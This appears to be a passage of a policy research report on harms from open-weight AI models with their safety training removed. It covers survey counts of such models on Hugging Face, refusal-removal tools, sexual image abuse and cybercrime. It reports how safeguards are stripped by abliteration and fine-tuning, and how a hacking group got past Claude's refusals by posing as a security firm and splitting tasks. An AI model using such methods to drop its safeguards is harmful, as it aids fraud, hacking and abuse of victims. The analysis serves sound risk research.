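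### From possible harm to actual harm

A worst-case test by a well-funded laboratory is meant to set an upper limit on what a hostile developer could achieve. OpenAI's limit may be too low even for 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small, their supporting software was simple, and they had not tried adding back the biology documents that had been filtered out. Better methods can also raise the limit after a model's release.

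In the formula for added harm, such tests, including Hossain and colleagues', help to estimate how much damage a use could do (*h*) and whether other tools would have served as well (*f*), but no laboratory test can measure the number of uses (*u*). Few criminals have a team of experts and millions of dollars for computing, but many could afford $200 or download a safety-stripped model that someone else has published. Most misuse of modified models probably involves abilities that the original already had.

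## Counts of published models with their safety training removed

People have already published on Hugging Face thousands of models with their safety training removed, so users who want such a model don't have to remove the training themselves. Three surveys counted the language models among them and reached widely different totals.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,598 models with their safety training removed by July 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports 8,608 by September 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

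### Why the totals differ

Nobody has tested every model on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues estimate that installing one takes at least 10 minutes, so installing the 700,000 models the site had in June 2024 would take one machine at least 13 years. All three surveys therefore relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions.

Lin and colleagues examined 17,104 models to reach their count of 11,598, although they describe the 11,598 as coming from more than 700,000. They found most of the 17,104 by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored". They then linked each model to the models and datasets its maker had used, and trained a classifier on 1,218 models with safeguards and 1,218 without. The classifier could flag a model with an uninformative description if, for example, its maker had trained it on a dataset of harmful answers. It labelled almost 99 per cent of the known examples correctly,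 although the labels for those examples came from the models' descriptions, not from tests of the models.

The survey's definition covers any language model without safeguards, including models that never had any. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are upstream developers' own releases, such as the first 7-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40 per cent of the total for all 11,598 models. The download figures are therefore a poor guide to the popularity of models with their safeguards removed.

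Sokhansanj also searched for words such as "uncensored", but added "roleplay", which can describe an ordinary storytelling model. Sokhansanj filtered out models that don't produce text, but didn't use a classifier to check whether anyone had weakened the safeguards of the rest.

10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates by searching for keywords and reviewing everything 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sorted them into originals, copies, merges and harmful datasets, and rejected 30 per cent as false matches. The company didn't check these labels against human ones, so the error rate is unknown. It also acknowledges that its searches missed private models and those on other websites.

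The two surveys differ most in what they count as one model. Compressed copies make up about three-quarters of Lin and colleagues' total. Without them, 2,951 models remain, fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. 10a Labs' originals and copies together number 11,635, almost the same as Lin and colleagues' total. The match is partly a coincidence, because the surveys cover different periods and only Lin and colleagues deliberately included models that never had safeguards.

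| Survey | Models published | How it identified them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Search terms, then a classifier using links between models and datasets | 11,598, including copies and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Search terms, including "roleplay" | 8,608, including copies |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Search terms and prolific accounts, then GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |

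Simpler counts vary too. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported about 7,000 models in November 2025, based on searches for two words. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on three tags. The two searches looked for different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the number fell.

### How often the models comply

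Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 judged the answers, and its judgement of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in 299 of the 300 answers checked.

The averages include some requests that few people outside China would call unsafe, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. The results for plainly harmful requests, such as writing a script to defraud elderly people, are more informative. Compliance with these rose from almost zero to more than 75 per cent.

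However, the 80 per cent figure does not apply to all 8,608 models. Of the 20 modified models in the test, 18 had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration suppresses refusals by editing a model's weights directly, without further training. The test therefore shows that models advertised as lacking safeguards usually do lack them, but it does not show how many of the models found by searching for "roleplay" had lost theirs.

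Lin and colleagues tested 84 models that their classifier had labelled as uncensored. These models answered 69 per cent of 55 harmful requests without a refusal, while 22 models with safeguards answered 23 per cent. Compressed copies were about as compliant as the models they came from, answering 68 per cent of the requests compared with 72 per cent.

A later test focused on terrorism produced a similar result. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in July 2026, reports that abliterated models have almost no safeguards.

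### Growth after an automated tool

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of its internal workings. A free tool then automated the process. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American public radio network NPR, describes the process as taking as little as a few minutes.

10a Labs found no models made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. People published an average of about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

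The number of producers, meaning accounts that had published at least one original, rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. On average, about 29 new producers joined each month before the tool appeared and 92 a month afterwards. These figures are good evidence for one step in Chan and colleagues' argument, that making modification easier brings in people who would not otherwise have modified models. They don't show that the newcomers intended harm.

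The tool probably wasn't the only cause. It accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people used it to make about 180 models a month and other methods to make about 155, which is still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of the growth may have begun before the tool appeared, or followed the release of new open-weight models that people wanted to modify.

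The earlier trend is unclear. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new models per month, including copies, rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj saw growth slow later in 2025 and suggested that upstream developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. The automated tool may therefore have sped up growth that had been slowing.

According to 10a Labs, 61 per cent of producers published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31 per cent of all originals. People who used the automated tool were more likely to publish again, even though they had had only a few months to do so. They averaged 4.6 models each, and fewer than half stopped after one, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of those who used fine-tuning.

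More originals don't necessarily give users more choice, since a tenth safety-stripped version of the same Qwen model adds little to the first nine. But one producer used the tool on 72 model families in 79 days. The first safety-stripped version of a new, more capable model could matter much more than hundreds of further versions of old ones.

Producers seem to modify whichever original models are popular at the time. The share of safety-stripped models based on Chinese originals rose from 1 per cent in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese models, as it does for ordinary derivatives.

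### Who makes the copies

10a Labs found that three accounts made 52 per cent of the 8,164 repackaged copies, and that one of them alone made 36 per cent. Only 24 per cent of producers also repackaged models.

Some of the repackagers run partly automated services that convert models on request. Safety-stripped models made up only 6 per cent of the output of one of the three accounts. People who convert models in bulk may therefore spread safety-stripped ones without intending to.

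On average, each original had 2.4 copies. One producer's 192 originals accounted for about 1,800 copies. Without that producer, the average is 1.9.

10a Labs argues that the copies keep a model available after Hugging Face removes the original. Lin and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other websites. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three large repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models still exist elsewhere.

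Removing a few large repackagers should reduce the supply more than removing as many small producers. But the effect might not last, because compressing a model is routine work that other accounts could take over, and Hugging Face offers an automatic conversion service.

Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. In Sokhansanj's data, models from five accounts received 60.6 per cent of all recorded downloads, and models from 20 accounts received 85.8 per cent. All the safety-stripped models together had about 43 million downloads, compared with 38 million for one popular Qwen model. Judging by downloads, safety-stripped models are a small share of open-weight model use.

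The surveys disagree about how much compressed copies matter. 10a Labs considers them essential to wide use, but Sokhansanj found that they received only 10.1 per cent of downloads. That figure is probably too low, because the largest repackager had 21.5 per cent of all downloads in the same data, and 10a Labs' figures suggest that this account mostly publishes compressed copies. Sokhansanj inferred compression from incomplete tags and had to exclude a third of the models from that analysis.

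### Safety-stripped models as a share of all models

Hugging Face added roughly 76,000 models a month in the first seven months of 2026. New safety-stripped originals were therefore a very small part of the total:

338 ÷ 76,000 ≈ 0.0044, or 0.44 per cent

The share is larger when copies are included. 10a Labs reports a peak of 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, apparently counting both copies and originals. That is 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of the 76,000 new models published each month. This comparison is fairer because the 76,000 also includes repackaged copies.

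Both percentages understate how common safety-stripped models are among conversational models, because many of the other models counted are small tools with no refusal training to remove. 10a Labs' data allow a rough estimate for one family of language models, Qwen. Chinese models account for 38 per cent of the 12,360 repositories in the data, and Qwen for 80 per cent of those, which gives about 3,800 safety-stripped Qwen repositories. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, so about 3 per cent of them were safety-stripped. The estimate is imprecise because the two counts used different rules.

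Safety-stripped models seem to be a rising share of new models on Hugging Face. The site grew from about 700,000 models in June 2024 to 2.43 million at the start of 2026, an average of roughly 95,000 new models a month. The earlier average of 89 safety-stripped originals a month was therefore about 0.1 per cent of new models, and the share has since risen more than fourfold. Most of the increase came from the jump in safety-stripped models, and the rest from slower growth of the site.

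Including copies makes the rise look much smaller. Lin and colleagues' 872 new models in March 2025 were about 0.9 per cent of the monthly average, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 per cent a year later in 10a Labs' data. But Lin and colleagues used a broader definition than 10a Labs, so the true increase may have been larger. NPR reports much faster growth for abliteration alone, from about 600 models in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026, but some of this could come from people switching to abliteration from other methods.

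A small share of uploads can account for most of the harm, for example if 99 per cent of new models are harmless and most people who want to misuse a model use the other 1 per cent. The base rate is still a useful check on the forecast. It shows that growth in the total number of models is almost no guide to growth in those with their safety training removed, because their number could double without visibly changing the total.

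### Applications built on these models

Applications built around safety-stripped models are better evidence of actual use than the model files are. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used such a model, recommended one or had one as the default. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of these, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. GitHub had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, so these applications were about one in 3,000 of them.

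The company classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. That category covers software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malicious code, but also software for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The company classed the other 75 per cent as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

Lin and colleagues had found a much lower share in an earlier, smaller sample. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing GitHub projects and identified 229 that used an uncensored model. They judged 14, or 6 per cent, to be malicious and considered most of the rest harmless. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, though one also imitated Hitler.

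The true share could have risen between the two surveys, but the definitions also differ. The share depends heavily on how reviewers classify hacking tools, which a security firm might use to test its own network. Only nine of 10a Labs' 1,643 applications were dedicated generators of malicious software. Lin and colleagues' figure is better supported for the projects they examined, because two people had to agree on each one. The 25 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

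Neither figure measures how many people used the software or were harmed by it. GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and 10a Labs' applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each. Most of these projects probably have few users, although people can run software without starring it. Lin and colleagues also found commercial websites and services advertised to criminals that use uncensored models, and these may reach more people than the GitHub projects do.

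The timing of the growth is a problem for the forecast because the increase sped up in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool produced its surge of new models and producers. People created about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The faster growth coincided with improvements to a service that lets people install a model with a single command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mentioned that service, while those for 14 per cent mentioned downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

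One family of models, available by default through the installation service, powers 30 per cent of the applications. Much of its popularity comes from being easy to install. This fits the earlier argument that one developer can supply many users, and it counts against a simple link between the number of developers and the amount of harm. Easier installation raised the number of uses (*u* in the formula for added harm) before the number of producers jumped.

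Installation became easier and growth sped up at about the same time, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. AI coding assistants were also making all kinds of software quicker to write. The monthly figures for applications stop in late 2025, shortly after the automated tool appeared, so they cannot show whether the extra models led to more applications in 2026.

### The dispute over Hugging Face's rules

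Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks platforms' terms, bans content that attempts to generate malicious code or is designed to "disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". A separate clause lets the company act against models case by case, even if they don't clearly fall into a banned category, but ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria. The company can therefore remove a safety-stripped model, but it has not banned such models as a group.

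Enforcement has depended largely on users reporting models. Lin and colleagues found that 16.5 per cent of the models in their survey had a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which they took to mean that Hugging Face had flagged those models for breaking its rules. This is probably a misreading, because Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the tag as one that people can add to a model's page to help others avoid violent and sexual content they didn't ask for.

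The rules became more controversial in 2026, when people began removing the safeguards from much stronger models. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that, by the end of that month, a Californian startup was selling access to a version that "doesn't say no". In September, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. Anthropic also found that, with its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

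In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker reported on 11 November that similar models were still available. One was another GLM-5.3 from the same maker with its safety training removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Another was a different developer's version, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not respond to questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

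The ban depends on what a model is designed for, so it is hard to apply to a general model with its refusals removed. A moderator may have little evidence of the model's purpose except its name and description, and an uploader can change both without changing the model.

Critics object mainly to how easy the models are to obtain. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic" and warned that anyone, whatever their intentions, could now get nearly the best AI capability. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought offering finished models to everyone was a different matter.

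Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that the way some of these models encourage users is more worrying than the information they provide. In demonstrations, abliterated models had responded cheerfully to plans for a bomb. Hunter feared the effect of such responses on someone with no other social contact.

The best-known defender of these models is Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated tool. He compares a model to a search engine and argues that criminals use such models as they use any other tool. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what is acceptable, and warns that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep the tool available in case websites remove the models made with it.

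Modified models also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, mentioned catching criminals and cybersecurity research. Hunter suggested that police could use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack. Some of these users could probably get models through a vetted programme instead of an open website, but that would not satisfy Weidmann, who objects to companies deciding who gets access.

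Researchers are divided too. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how a small part of a model's internal workings controls whether the model refuses a request, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is more convincing for information that is easy to find than for a model that can write a working attack. Woodward's argument depends on how many people would misuse a model with its safety training already removed but could not, or would not, remove it themselves. The automated tool has made that group smaller, at least among people with a suitable computer. The removal of the model in October could not show how large the group is, because anyone who wanted that model could use a similar one from the same maker.

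## Case evidence on sexual image abuse

Kapoor and colleagues expected open-weight models to add substantial harm in sexual image abuse, because fine-tuning lets people depict a particular person. To confirm this for a given image, researchers must trace it to a real victim and to a modified model that the offender could not easily have replaced. They have strong evidence of real victims and of models made for abuse, but can seldom link an image to the model that produced it.

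### The claim about modified open-weight models

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It cites a 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed; a University of Oxford study of models on two sharing websites; and 2024 figures from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States.

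Some of these sources support the claim better than others. The Oxford study counted published models that depict identifiable people, mostly women, so it cannot show which tools offenders use most often to make images of children. The American centre depends largely on reports from online companies, which see what people share on their services but not the software on an offender's own computer. The IWF is best placed to judge, because its analysts examine the images and read offenders' forums.

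The IWF repeated this judgement in March 2026, writing in *Harm without limits* that open-source models "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders. This is an expert assessment, and it isn't based on a count of images by model.

The IWF gives several reasons why offenders prefer open-weight models. Offenders can customise these models and also run them privately, with no restrictions on requests and no moderation. Restrictions and moderation can be absent even when offenders use a model exactly as its upstream developer released it. The evidence that offenders prefer open-weight models is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer modified ones.

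### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 4,586 were images, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, and 3,443 were videos. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total was 14 per cent higher than in 2024, which implies about 7,040 items in 2024. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos, so the number of images must have fallen by about a third in 2025.

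From January to June 2026, the charity's analysts assessed 6,310 such images, which was already about 40 per cent above the total for all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). At the same pace, the 2026 total would be 12,620 images, which is 2.8 times the 2025 total but only 1.8 times the 2024 total, so comparing with 2025 alone makes growth look steeper than it was over the longer period.

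| Period | AI-generated images | AI-generated videos | Reports containing AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,030 (implied) | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | Not included in the count | Not included in the count |

The number of reports rose by 154 per cent in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), but the number of items rose by only 14 per cent. If all the items came from these reports, the average report contained about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. A few large collections can therefore greatly change the yearly total of items, so the number of reports is probably a better guide to how widely the material has spread.

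Both measures also count only items that analysts can identify as AI-generated from their source or metadata, and the IWF acknowledges that the true number may be higher. Analysts could once rely on an artificial, airbrushed look, but many images from 2025 resembled ordinary amateur photographs. The undercount has probably grown as a result, which would hide part of any increase. However, the IWF searches for material as well as acting on public reports, so a change in where its analysts search could raise the figures without any change in the amount of abuse.

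AI-generated material is still a small share of abuse imagery, making up 1 per cent of the 449,298 images that the IWF acted on in 2025. The charity confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse images of all kinds that year, up from 291,730 in 2024, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About 0.16 per cent of these reports contained AI-generated material, up from 0.07 per cent the year before.

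The AI-generated videos tended to be more extreme. Analysts put 65 per cent of them in the most serious category under British law, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos. This difference is relevant to harm per use, although the legal category reflects what a video depicts and does not measure the effect on the person in it.

Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

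Only a small fraction of victims are likely to contact such a service. The IWF cites a study by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol in 11 countries, in which at least 1.2 million children disclosed that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The abuse clearly has real victims on a large scale, but neither the study's total nor Report Remove's figures show which models were involved.

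### What analysts can learn about the model

An image file sometimes records which model and adapters produced it, but this metadata is often missing, and analysts usually cannot identify them from the image itself. The IWF does not publish a breakdown of its yearly totals by model.

The charity has better evidence from the models it finds. In December 2025 its analysts examined one forum on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities, and found 202 custom models on offer. Some were models of identified victims of child sexual abuse, child actors or other well-known children. Analysts have also found subscription services that let customers generate images with models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims.

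One survivor, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties. Offenders have trained adapters on the images of her abuse and shared the adapters for free. The case clearly involves a modified model and a real victim. The original model had no particular ability to depict her, and the adapters gave it that ability. Such cases are the strongest evidence linking modified models to harm to real people.

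The number of such victims is unknown. The 202 models came from a single forum, some depicted no particular person, and several models can depict the same child. The IWF believes many more models exist on private devices and encrypted networks that its analysts cannot see. It has not published a yearly count of custom models, so the evidence does not show how fast their number is growing.

Analysts also saw forum members warn each other against cloud services, which run on a company's servers, because the company could keep records and identify them. Some forums banned people who used such services. This is some evidence that these offenders would not readily replace a model on their own computer with a commercial image generator, even one that would produce the same picture. In the formula for added harm, *f* (the fraction of harm that other tools would not have produced) is probably high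 for models made to depict known victims. It is lower for models that merely produce sexual content, since an open-weight model might do that without modification.

In February 2025, police from 19 countries, supported by Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. Criminal investigations like this could identify which models made the images, but investigators have had little reason to do so, because in countries where such images are illegal, prosecutors can usually prove the offence without that information.

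### Published models of identifiable people

For adult victims, the best evidence on modified models is *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study cited in the November 2025 update. The study found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people, nearly all on one website for sharing image models. People had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 downloads each.

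The researchers, who work at the Oxford Internet Institute, based this total on the "Celebrity" tag that uploaders could add to a model on the website. An initial check showed that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of a real person, usually named in the title. The researchers collected every model with the tag, along with its upload date, number of downloads and description. They then searched the descriptions and other tags for sexual terms, because they considered it unethical to generate images with the models.

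In a second part of the study, the researchers gathered 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from that website and Hugging Face. They left out repackaged copies and models with few downloads. They read each variant's name and description to judge whether it depicted a real person and, if it did, recorded the person's apparent gender. About 2,000 variants depicted real people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. Nothing suggested that any of the people had consented. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

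The growth figures fit the idea that people modify models more when doing so is easier. Production of these models accelerated after Flux came out in August 2024. Most were adapters, which people can train on an ordinary home computer. An adapter that depicts one person is a modification by any definition, so a downstream developer was certainly involved.

The 15 million downloads are good evidence that many people wanted such models, but Hawkins and colleagues did not measure how much sexual abuse resulted or how many victims there were. Many of the models had descriptions that signalled sexual use, but others may have been used for jokes, fan art or political fakes. A download may lead to no images or to thousands. The count also leaves out models whose makers did not use the tag and anything people shared privately.

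A model of a private person can do harm even if only one person uses it, such as a former partner or classmate, so the small average number of downloads per model is not reassuring.

### The audit of image tools on Hugging Face

A more recent audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), observed what people tried to do on Hugging Face's Spaces, which are small applications that run a model in a web browser. Users need no technical skill and no software beyond the browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin carried out the audit for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms.

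For the audit, in June 2026, Bouchaud collected up to 100 of the most popular Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had a language model review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3 per cent of these showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. Bouchaud then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on a computer-generated picture of a person. Seven produced an undressed version, although Bouchaud did not try to get around any safeguards.

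For the third part, AI Forensics put its own image-editing Spaces on the site. They looked like working tools but returned an error message to every user and never generated an image. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model sorted the submissions, and the researchers checked part of its work by hand. The model classed about 790 of them, or 73 per cent, as sexual. Of these, 83 per cent were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95 per cent of cases. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 per cent, targeted a minor.

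Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73 per cent a lower bound for such tools because they did not advertise their Spaces for sexual content. That is plausible but uncertain, because they recorded no accounts, to protect privacy, and a few persistent users could have sent many of the submissions. People may also try sexual requests on an unfamiliar tool because other tools have blocked them. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6 per cent of requests. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest showed real people, since some users may have uploaded AI-generated pictures.

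The audit does not establish whether the seven compliant models had been modified, which is the most important question for the forecast. If an upstream developer's own model undresses people on request, fine-tuning did not make that abuse possible. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that Hugging Face hosts some models designed specifically to undress people, which are very likely derivatives, but they do not identify which of the nine tested models were derivatives.

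Nearly all the Spaces in the audit involve a downstream developer who left out a safeguard, under Williams and colleagues' broad definition, which includes scaffolding even if the developer changed no weights. If the definition required a change to the weights, the number could be anywhere from none to all of them.

### Abuse through services used as released

Some sexual image abuse involves no downstream developer. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes how users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, turn ordinary photographs into sexualised images, mostly of women but also of children. They used the service as the company offered it. Hawkins and colleagues had written in 2025 that filters often made such images harder to produce with closed models. The Grok case showed that this protection depends on each company's decisions, and a company that relaxes its filters can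 immediately give millions of users the ability to make such images.

"Nudify" apps, which generate fake nude images from photographs, are harder to classify because their operators have no reason to disclose whether they run fine-tuned derivatives, unmodified open-weight models or another company's paid service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, found that YouTube and X directed over 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026).

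Most people who use these apps have probably never modified a model. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea, a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024 affected more than 200 schools and universities, and more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers.

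Image-editing tools may also be making fine-tuning less necessary. When Kapoor and colleagues made their assessment in early 2024, realistic images of a particular person generally required an open-weight model trained on pictures of that person. The models in the AI Forensics test edited a single picture supplied by the user, without training on the person in it. The IWF reports that single applications can now do what used to take several tools and some expertise. As this continues, abuse could rise quickly while the share that depends on custom models falls.

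The IWF's rising totals cannot by themselves confirm the forecast that harms from modified models will rise. The increase from 4,586 images in a year to 6,310 in six months could reflect more custom models, better unmodified ones, easier-to-use apps or more searching by analysts. The case that offenders use modified models is strongest for those in closed forums, who avoid commercial services and exchange models of known victims. It is much weaker for pupils who target classmates, because they can choose from many apps and services.

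### Platform bans and new offences

Rules against these models existed long before most of them appeared online. The website that hosted nearly all of the models studied in *Deepfakes on Demand* prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people, yet Hawkins and colleagues found many models there whose descriptions suggested they were meant for making such images. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors, but in 2026 a simple search still returned tools for undressing people in images.

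Hugging Face has relied on outside reports to find sexual image tools, as it has with safety-stripped language models. In July 2025, the company had not acted a week after the news site 404 Media reported on models for making deepfake porn, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they found. Automatic checks could reduce the need for such reports. An August update to AI Forensics' summary of *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that tests Spaces and flags those able to produce non-consensual sexual images.

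Nobody seems to have published a count of these models before and after a ban, so the ban's effect on supply is unknown. Removal should at least make the models harder for casual users to find. It probably does less to stop committed offenders, since adapters are small files that work offline and that people can share privately after a website deletes them.

Britain has gone further and made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was still part of a bill before Parliament when the IWF published its report in March 2026, and was law by October. The IWF's latest image count ends in June, so the law had little or no time to affect it. Many of the images also come from people outside Britain, to whom the offence may not apply.

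In March 2026 the United States had no federal law that explicitly criminalised AI models designed to produce abuse images, although 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images. EU institutions were negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing such models.

In June 2026 the European Parliament also approved a ban, due to take effect on 2 December, on AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images. The ban extends to systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images, so it could apply to a commercial service or an unmodified model, whereas the British offence depends on what a model was designed to do. If most abuse is moving to general image editors, the European ban covers more of the problem, though the British offence is aimed more precisely at models like those that depict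 Olivia.

The new offences may also improve the evidence. To convict someone of adapting a model for abuse, prosecutors have to examine the model and show what it was designed to do, which they rarely needed to do when only the images were illegal. Court records could then show how often offenders train their own models rather than obtain them from others, and which original models they start from.

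## Case evidence on cybercrime

Most of the evidence on which models cybercriminals use comes from what criminals advertise and what AI companies notice on their own servers. Victims of hacking or fraud see a false email, a stolen file or a demand for money, but these don't identify the model the criminal used. In image abuse cases, investigators sometimes find the model itself.

### Criminal services that run on uncensored models

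By 2024, researchers had examined 212 cases of criminal services built on language models. According to Lin and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, the services wrote phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), built fake websites and produced code for attacks. The researchers identified eight models behind the services. Some services used uncensored models, while others sent customers' requests to commercial models with prompts that got past the safeguards. Because there were so few models, many services probably shared one, so growth in the number of criminal services would not mean that more people were modifying models.

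In a 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues looked for uncensored models in web applications listed in seven public directories of AI tools. They found 188 applications, which used 543 models between them. They confirmed that 173 of these models were uncensored and traced them to 98 published models. The uncensored models powered 52 of the applications, or 28 per cent. One application reportedly has more than 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 users paid, it would take in about $280,000 a month.

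Much of what the 52 applications offered is not cybercrime in the usual sense. They offered help with hacking and malicious code, but also uncensored chat and erotic role-play. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, although written erotica about adults is legal in many countries. Some of the applications may also run on models originally released without safeguards. The applications show that people make money from uncensored models, but they are weak evidence of how much crime depends on modification.

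Underground forums provide more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three forums, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the chatbots that other criminals sell, and shared scripts for doing so. This fits Chan and colleagues' argument about newcomers. However, 32 is a small number, and a listing does not show whether anyone used the model to commit a crime.

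### Attacks with unmodified commercial models

The best-documented attacks involving AI used commercial models with unmodified weights. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe points to two cases that Anthropic uncovered. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a hacking group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few.

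The group in the November case got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm and dividing the work into tasks that looked innocent. It also built its own software around Claude to run the attacks. Under Williams and colleagues' broad definition, building that software makes the group a downstream developer, even though the group changed no weights. A count of harms from modified models could therefore include or leave out one of the most important cases on record, depending on how it defines a modified model.

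These cases show that criminals can do serious damage without changing a model's weights, but they don't show that criminals usually work this way. AI companies can search their own records for misuse, whereas nobody keeps such records for a model on an attacker's computer. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with commercial models and 100 with modified open-weight models. If companies detect and publish 10 per cent of the attacks that used their services, and investigators trace 1 per cent of the attacks that used modified models, the public record will contain ten cases with commercial models and one with a modified model.

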